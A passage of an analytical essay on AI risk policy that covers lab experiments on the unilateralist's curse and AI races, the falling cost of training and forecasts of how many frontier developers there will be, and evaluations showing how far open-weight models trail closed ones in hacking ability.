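People can also share a goal but disagree about whether an action serves it, which produces the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on such decisions with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In a real case that the paper mentions, one team synthesised the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other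 scientists might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to act when acting looked worthwhile. The tendency to act was usually stronger, and people acted too often. The dislike of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

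Experiment 5 isolates the problem in an economic game, whose rules Baldava reconstructs in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation made for a course in 2025. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each member of a group privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes and has a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. The group must open B if at least one member insists on it, and otherwise opens A. Before seeing a clue, each member sets a threshold, the lowest reliability at which they would insist on B.

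The best threshold rises with the size of the group, because a member's insistence matters only if all the others hold back. The next table uses Baldava's approximations of the participants' average thresholds for a prize of one cent and of the equilibrium thresholds. The chances of opening B when the prize is in A follow from the rules if all members use the same threshold.

| Group size | People's average threshold | Equilibrium threshold | Wrong openings, people's threshold | Wrong openings, equilibrium |
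|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 46% | 10% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 94% | 6% |

These figures come from a fitted model, so they are more useful for comparing small and large groups than as exact results. In groups of three, people set almost the right threshold. In groups of fifty, they should be far more careful, but the average threshold is only about one percentage point higher. Raising the prize from a cent to a dollar adds 4.4 points, which makes people in small groups slightly too cautious and hardly helps in large ones.

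People's thresholds also differ widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points in the simulation. Because the boldest members decide the outcome, the average threshold understates the danger. In a group of ten, allowing for this variation raises the chance of a wrong opening from 46% to just over half.

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more optimistic, citing experiments in which people behaved quite rationally in various contexts. The results for groups of three fit that view. They also suggest that careful judgement may be enough when three companies have a capability, but probably not when thirty do.

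The aversion to responsibility may be weaker when people can make money. Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people money for agreeing to the killing of laboratory mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, where a single agreement was enough to have eight mice killed. People agreed significantly more often in the groups, largely because they believed somebody else would agree anyway. An AI company can reason the same way about a capability it expects a rival to release, and this reasoning becomes more persuasive as the number of rivals grows.

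### AI agents as players

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 fairly small open-weight language models in a ten-player minimum-effort game. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. About 64% of the results were close to the best possible one, in which everyone chooses 10. The researchers put the average effort of human players in such games at only 3 or 4.

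This is weak evidence that AI agents are better at restraint. The agents had no real stakes, and the researchers tested one model at a time, so each agent played with copies of itself, which are likely to reason alike. The same models did badly in another game that rewarded selfishness, in which ten agents shared a pool of 100 units. An agent gained 1 for every unit it took, while a unit left in the pool gave 0.3 to each of the ten. Each agent therefore did better by taking, but the group as a whole got three times as much from a unit left in the pool. Only 0.5% of the results came near the best outcome.

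Language models are also not reliable stand-ins for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare the two and finds that the models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

In the minimum-effort game, a student who chose 6 while everyone else chose 7 lost ten cents, but a company that releases a model while its rivals hold back may gain customers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a game with this temptation. They paired 338 people online, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round a player chose safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. From the sixth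 round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies shared them.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, if both players are always safe, each earns 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7 units.

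People often chose unsafe development in all three versions. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people were not more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people tended to follow their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker, because its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis includes their first-round choice.

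This lends some support to Anthropic's prediction that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though the analysis cannot prove that one player's move caused the other's. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so players had more reason to be careful than a company would if any harm from its releases fell mostly on outsiders.

The sums in all these games were small. Students in Van Huyck and colleagues' study could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. Lewis and colleagues' results suggest that higher stakes make people more cautious, but their players all wanted the same outcome. For a company, higher stakes can mean both a larger private profit from release and greater public harm, so higher stakes could make it more cautious or less.

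The students also got faster feedback than AI companies may get. They learned the group's lowest effort after every round and could respond immediately, but a company may not know for months what a rival has trained or how well its safeguards work. Slow feedback could delay the kind of collapse seen in the large groups, because a company cannot copy a lapse it has not noticed. It also makes it harder for careful companies to reassure one another. Finally, a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a student who chose 1 could choose 7 in the next round.

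## How many developers can reach a given capability

The experiments suggest that a group of three careful developers might hold back where a group of thirty would not. The number of developers who can reach a given capability depends on what it costs to train a model that has it, how many organisations can pay, and how easily the rest can get such a model without training one. The training cost has fallen quickly for years, but the improvements that let poorer developers catch up also let the richest build stronger models. A growing number of capable developers is therefore most worrying if old capabilities stay dangerous after newer ones appear.

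### Why training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two simple functions. A developer spends i dollars on computing power for training. The price-performance of its chips, H, determines how many operations b the money buys:

b = H(i).

Algorithmic efficiency, A, determines the performance p of a model trained with that many operations, provided the developer has enough data:

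p = A(b).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

p = A(H(i)).

Compute efficiency is the performance a developer gets for its money. Better chips and better training methods both raise it. In 2017, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000. By 2021, it cost $5.

On a graph of performance against spending, an improvement in either function shifts the curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less and more organisations can afford it. The upward shift is called the performance effect because the same spending buys a better model.

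Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, whose yearly budgets stay fixed. At first none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot afford. If the capability is dangerous, a government could supervise the few organisations that have it at first, but probably not the great many that have it later.

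Leading developers widen their lead by increasing their spending, designing their own chips and keeping their best methods secret. A performance ceiling narrows the lead. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeable advantage at that task, and latecomers can match the leaders.

### How fast the cost falls

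The trend in chips is fairly well measured. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, and Epoch AI's detailed analysis gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The growth was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

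Some developers pay much less than others for computing power. Google's TPU v6e chip provides about two and a half times as much rated performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while most developers pay Nvidia's market price.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, in which developers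 teach it to follow instructions and reason.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency across all of training, including the effect of better data, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate is uncertain partly because companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and partly because tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old and new models on one scale.

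The most relevant rate for the spread of a capability is how quickly others can match an existing model. The December 2025 essay *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* tries to measure this directly. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten tests, and fits a line to the decline over time for each score. The compute required falls by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average factor of close to 60.

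The separate lines range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, and some are based on only two or three models. A critic in the comments argued that this wide range made the method unreliable, and that later models may be better tuned to the tests without being more useful. But the same critic forecast that the compute needed for one of these scores would fall thirteenfold over the following year. The essay's expected rate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

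The gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms multiply. If algorithms improve tenfold in a year and chips by 49%, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 15. The factor is 3 with Epoch AI's low figure for algorithms and 75 with its high figure. Over two years, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to about $110 million under the low estimate and to less than $200,000 under the high one.

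### Whether small developers benefit equally

An average rate may hide large differences between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the gains from modern training methods came from. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half, and the reduction was similar at every size they tested.

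The big exception was the change from LSTMs, an older design that processes a text word by word, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The advantage of transformers therefore grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when developers changed how they divide compute between model size and training data.

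Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, all the improvements since 2012 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. For very small runs, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the experiments left out. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have contributed only a factor of 20 in a decade, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones.

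Other researchers disagree about how firm this conclusion is. Ho and colleagues had looked for such an effect in their historical data and judged it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large training runs as established. Epoch AI finds the experiments persuasive but notes that they stop at around 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the headline figures depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

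The experiments also leave out data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the contributions of newer model designs and newer training data between 2019 and 2025, and found that data accounted for most of the improvement. Some of the best modern datasets are public, so a small developer can download them.

A "small" run here is 10¹⁶ FLOP, a billionth of the size at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The results of Gundlach and colleagues therefore apply more to a student with one graphics card than to a company with $100 million to spend. Such a company may still soon be able to afford a capability that was first reached at great expense, because efficiency gains have been greatest for large runs. If the bias towards scale is real, the cost should start to fall more slowly before the student can afford the capability.

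*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. All ten major developers in the study got more performance from the same compute than small developers did, with an estimated advantage of 2.3 times for DeepSeek and about 60 times for Microsoft.

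Small developers produced some of the models that needed the least compute to reach low levels of performance. Among the major developers, the least compute needed to reach 15% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Training on the output of stronger models may explain some of that difference, so these figures do not show that small developers could have made the same progress alone.

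### From a falling cost to a number of developers

Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today, that five organisations can afford it, and that the cost falls by a factor of three each year. How quickly the number of capable developers grows then depends on how many organisations have smaller budgets. If the number able to spend x dollars is proportional to 1/x, it triples each year. If it is proportional to 1/√x, it grows only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year.

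| Years from now | Cost of training | Developers, if 1/x | Developers, if 1/√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | $333 million | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | $111 million | 45 | 15 |
| 3 | $37 million | 135 | 26 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. If each developer independently had a 5% risk of a harmful release, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance of at least one release would be 23% with five developers, 54% with fifteen and 90% with forty-five. The overall risk therefore depends as much on how budgets are distributed among developers as on how far costs fall, and nobody has measured that distribution well.

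A threefold fall is also at the slow end of the estimates. If the cost fell by a factor of 15 each year, the training run would cost about $4.5 million after two years. The first rule would then give about 1,100 developers and the second about 75. The figure of 1,100 is hard to believe, because a large training run also requires engineers with rare skills, and most organisations that could pay for one have no reason to.

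Meanwhile, the leaders would also advance. In the table's example, a developer that kept spending $1 billion could after two years train a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start. But Epoch AI reports that spending on frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leader's model after two years would have cost about $110 billion to train at the start.

### Forecasts of how many large models there will be

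*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will be trained with more than a given amount of compute. Governments have used compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American export framework of January 2025 used 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning first project the world's total compute for AI, which in their median case grows 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Finally, they draw individual models at random until the compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals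 in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, which can never fall, and the third counts only one year's releases, but the contrast remains when all three are counted by year. The medians imply about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, while the number of models that use nearly as much compute as the largest run hardly changes.

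The forecast of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest is stable mainly because it assumes that training compute will stay about as concentrated as it has been. In a typical run of the forecast, the largest model uses about 16% of the year's training compute, so the total is 6.3 times what that model uses. Nine-tenths of the total, or 5.7 times the largest model's compute, goes to models within a factor of ten of it. If these models' compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average 39% of the largest model's. Dividing 5.7 by 0.39 gives about 15 models, however much compute the world has.

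Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. They had used those years to build the model, so this was an easier test than predicting unfamiliar data.

The counts published since then fit the forecast so far. Epoch AI had found about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP when Kumar and Manning published in April 2025. Its list of known models above that threshold, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33, already more than the lower end of the forecast for the end of the year, 32. Epoch AI was unsure whether another 22 models belonged on the list. It had to infer the compute of many models from their test scores or their developers' resources, so later counts are likely to be uncertain too.

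Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date is 24. Both forecasts use the same database of past models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. They differ more on how many models will be near the largest training run. Epoch AI's median rises to only 11 a year by 2030, and its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

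### Models and developers

A count of models overstates the number of developers, because the leading companies train several each. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve organisations. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and Zhipu made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each.

Even fewer developers are near the top of the list. The largest training run was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only five developers (xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model within a factor of ten of that, and Meta was still training its model. Some models on the list have no compute estimate, but they all belong to OpenAI or Google, so they would not add a sixth developer.

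The median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would mean 60 developers if the ratio of models to developers stayed the same. The true number is likely to be lower because existing developers will keep adding models.

Kumar and Manning's method also links the number of possible developers to how concentrated compute is. If the largest run takes half of all training compute in a year, at most two developers can work at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. They expected the field to become less concentrated as newcomers joined.

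In late 2026 the strongest generally available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta have the computing power to compete. SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data centre, and Epoch AI expects one that Meta is building to have more than twice its capacity by January 2028. According to a list compiled by Epoch AI, Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance also had enough hardware for very large training runs at the time. In China, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent train strong models, usually some months behind the American leaders. About a dozen organisations are therefore at or near the frontier, though the boundary is a matter of judgement.

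Staying in the leading group is becoming much more expensive. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments and investors can also pay for training, but few organisations can spend on this scale.

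### Fixed and relative danger

Whether the number of developers who can build dangerous models is rising depends on what makes a capability dangerous. The danger may begin at a fixed level of capability, so that a model able to help design a deadly virus is just as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026. If so, the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers who can reach that level.

Counts based on compute understate this growth because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and that algorithms improve tenfold in a year, so that it takes only 10²⁵ in 2027. By Kumar and Manning's medians, there would be about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 40 above 10²⁵ in 2027. A law that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would cover only about 23 of those 40. Barnett therefore argues that a compute limit meant to prevent a dangerous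 capability would have to fall over time. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train such a model, this kind of limit would probably become unworkable.

Thresholds of this size may already be too high for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help with biological weapons, although they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

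The danger may instead depend on how far a model is behind the best ones, if defenders use the best models to repair flaws before attackers can find them with weaker ones. A model two years behind the frontier might then pose little threat even if thousands of people could train it. The developers that matter would be those near the frontier, whose number stays roughly flat in the forecasts.

This works only if defenders have access to the best models and act on what they find. In some fields, even a better model may not help much. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped create. The leaders' advantage would also shrink if defensive models reached a performance ceiling, because attackers could then catch up.

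Hacking therefore probably falls between the two cases, and biological weapons are closer to the first. A restraint regime for hacking tools might achieve a good deal by covering a dozen developers near the frontier and giving defenders early access. For a biological capability, the regime would have to cover more developers as the cost of training fell.

### Ways to obtain a capability without a frontier training run

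All these counts assume that a developer trains its own model from scratch. Open weights, distillation and theft let others avoid most of the cost of training.

#### Open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

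Developers can also train a downloaded model further, but the forecasts largely ignore the resulting models. Epoch AI, for example, counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Such training can add a lot of capability. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching a model to reason at length improves it as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although the model then costs more to run. A group that could not afford to train V3 might therefore still be able to improve it. There is less room for easy gains when the original developer has already done this training, as the makers of leading open models now usually have.

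Before an open release, the number of developers who can reach a capability is the number of organisations that can afford the training run. Afterwards, anyone with suitable hardware has the capability, and the number who can go somewhat further depends on the much lower cost of additional training. A single release can therefore spread a capability further than several years of falling costs. How much it spreads depends on how far the released model trails the frontier.

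#### Distillation

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a small "student" model that learned from the output of a "teacher", the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. The 3% figure doesn't include the compute that another developer had already used to train BERT.

The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights. Buying access to the teacher and collecting enough of its answers can be enough, so other developers can reproduce some of a closed-weight model's abilities even if its weights never leave its developer's computers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic is well placed to detect such a campaign because it can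 see the traffic on its own service, but it also competes with the companies it accused. Even a complete record of the questions would not show how much of Moonshot's later progress came from the answers.

Distillation makes it harder to interpret how quickly followers have caught up. If they match a model within a year partly by training on its outputs, their speed depends on access to it. If a leading developer kept a new model for internal use, followers could not train on its outputs, and the capability might spread more slowly than past trends suggest. The most advanced developer's restraint can therefore limit what less constrained developers achieve, which the simple weakest-link picture leaves out.

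The protection would be incomplete because rivals can learn from older models already available, and once a developer announces a breakthrough, they know the goal is achievable and worth pursuing. Blocking suspicious accounts can also slow distillation, but a developer that sells its model to millions of customers will find it hard to distinguish every query used for distillation from ordinary use.

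#### Theft

Model weights can be stolen even if the developer gives outsiders no access to the model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and large terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief gets all of a frontier model's abilities at once, whereas distillation requires further training and usually produces a weaker copy. Theft takes skill at breaking into networks or help from an insider, so an organisation with little computing power and no AI researchers may still be able to obtain a model. Forecasts based on training budgets leave out such organisations.

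A government that steals a model for its intelligence service has good reason to keep it secret, while a criminal group might sell it or post it online. Because a model can be stolen, a developer's decision not to release it does not fully contain it. Barnett argues for a similar reason that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. Once such a model exists, governments would have to watch the small clusters of chips that could run a copy, as well as the large ones needed for training.

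People can also carry training methods from one company to another without taking any weights. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that frontier developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, and that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees changed jobs. This secrecy slows followers, but an engineer who remembers which experiments worked can save a new employer a lot of compute.

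## How far openly released models trail restricted ones

The effect of an open-weight release on other developers' restraint depends on how far the model trails the frontier. On most tests of hacking ability in 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed-weight ones. The open-weight models had almost caught up at finding software flaws, but they were much weaker at long attacks that a model must carry out alone.

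### What the lag measures

Let F(t) be the performance of the best model in existence at time t, and R(t) the performance of the best model that people can use with few restrictions. If the less restricted model trails by L months, then

R(t) = F(t − L),

so it offers today what the frontier offered L months ago. For hacking, R(t) in practice means the best open-weight model.

The lag between restricted and openly released models, L, is the longest head start that restraint can give. Suppose a careful developer builds the first model with a disruptive capability on 1 January and never releases it to the public. If L is five months, anyone can download a model with the same capability from 1 June. Defenders who receive the careful developer's model on 1 February have four months to use it before then. The developer cannot extend that period by withholding its model for longer, unless its restraint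 also slows the followers, for instance by keeping them from distilling the model.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag, L, as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed-weight model scored at least as high. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index of ability when Zhipu released it in June 2026, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. Both scored about 51 points, while the best closed-weight model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

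The rule gives the lag on the day of release. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. If such models come out every two months, and each is four months behind at release, the lag varies between four and six months and averages five.

### The British tests of July 2026

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out in April. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks that tested single skills, such as cryptography or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 called for experts with more than ten years of practice. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus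 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also let the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. On this test, V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than AISI's headline figure of seven months.

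AISI gives the network less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. It seems to have shortened since then, although two models in 2026 are a small sample for inferring a trend.

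The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help if the model fails through bad luck but not if it lacks a necessary skill.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights later that month. A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed "significantly below" the newest leading models.

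One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model must write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

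On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed-weight models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

### Why the two reports give different impressions

AISI's July study measures how long open-weight models take to match closed-weight ones. The joint assessment measures how far Kimi K3 falls short of the best models available now. The two measures can diverge when the best models improve at an uneven pace. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

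Suppose the best closed-weight score is 30% in February, 60% in April and 75% in July. An open-weight model that scores 30% in July is five months behind, but its score is less than half the current best. The five-month lag also does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match the jump to 60%. They would be four months behind if they reached it in August and eight months behind if they reached it in December. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the April jump.

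The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds the Kimi K3 results consistent with a lag of four to seven months.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as success. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones and GPT-5.5 the second. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so Kimi K3 was little more than three months behind if a single completion is enough, but it had not caught up if a model must complete the attack in most attempts.

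An attacker may need only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. On a real network, the failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

Whether open-weight models could repeat the April jump became clearer within weeks. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them on 25 August, three days early, as noze's *GLM-5.3* notes. *GLM-5.3* (GLM-5-Team, 2026), the developer's description of the model, includes these results:

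| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in 869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed-weight models in the comparison at finding flaws. It was still well behind them at exploiting flaws, though it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on that task.

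GLM-5.3 was much closer to the older Mythos Preview. Zhipu reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu's scores for two other models are two or three points higher than CAISI's, so its figure for GLM-5.3 may be slightly high, but the gap is still small. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) put the two models in the same class. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. By these measures, open-weight models took about four and a half months to come close to matching April's jump in capability.

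Epoch AI's cyber index shows a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed-weight models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its release, GLM-5.3 is level with models from the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two estimates may both be right, because a model can match another at building exploits and still be weaker across a wider range of tasks.

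The security company Irregular tests whether models can carry out multi-stage attacks, finding their own route through a network and recovering from failures. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of these scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed-weight models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to complete one. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once by late October. In separate evaluations that were not identical, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, according to Realtid. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of security knowledge.

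Two comparisons from November fit this explanation:

- The testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek open-weight model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that DeepSeek's model met 73% of the goals on two simulated networks and OpenAI's 81%. In the harder scenario, which required crossing from one company's network into another's, the scores were 21 and 27 out of 31. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.
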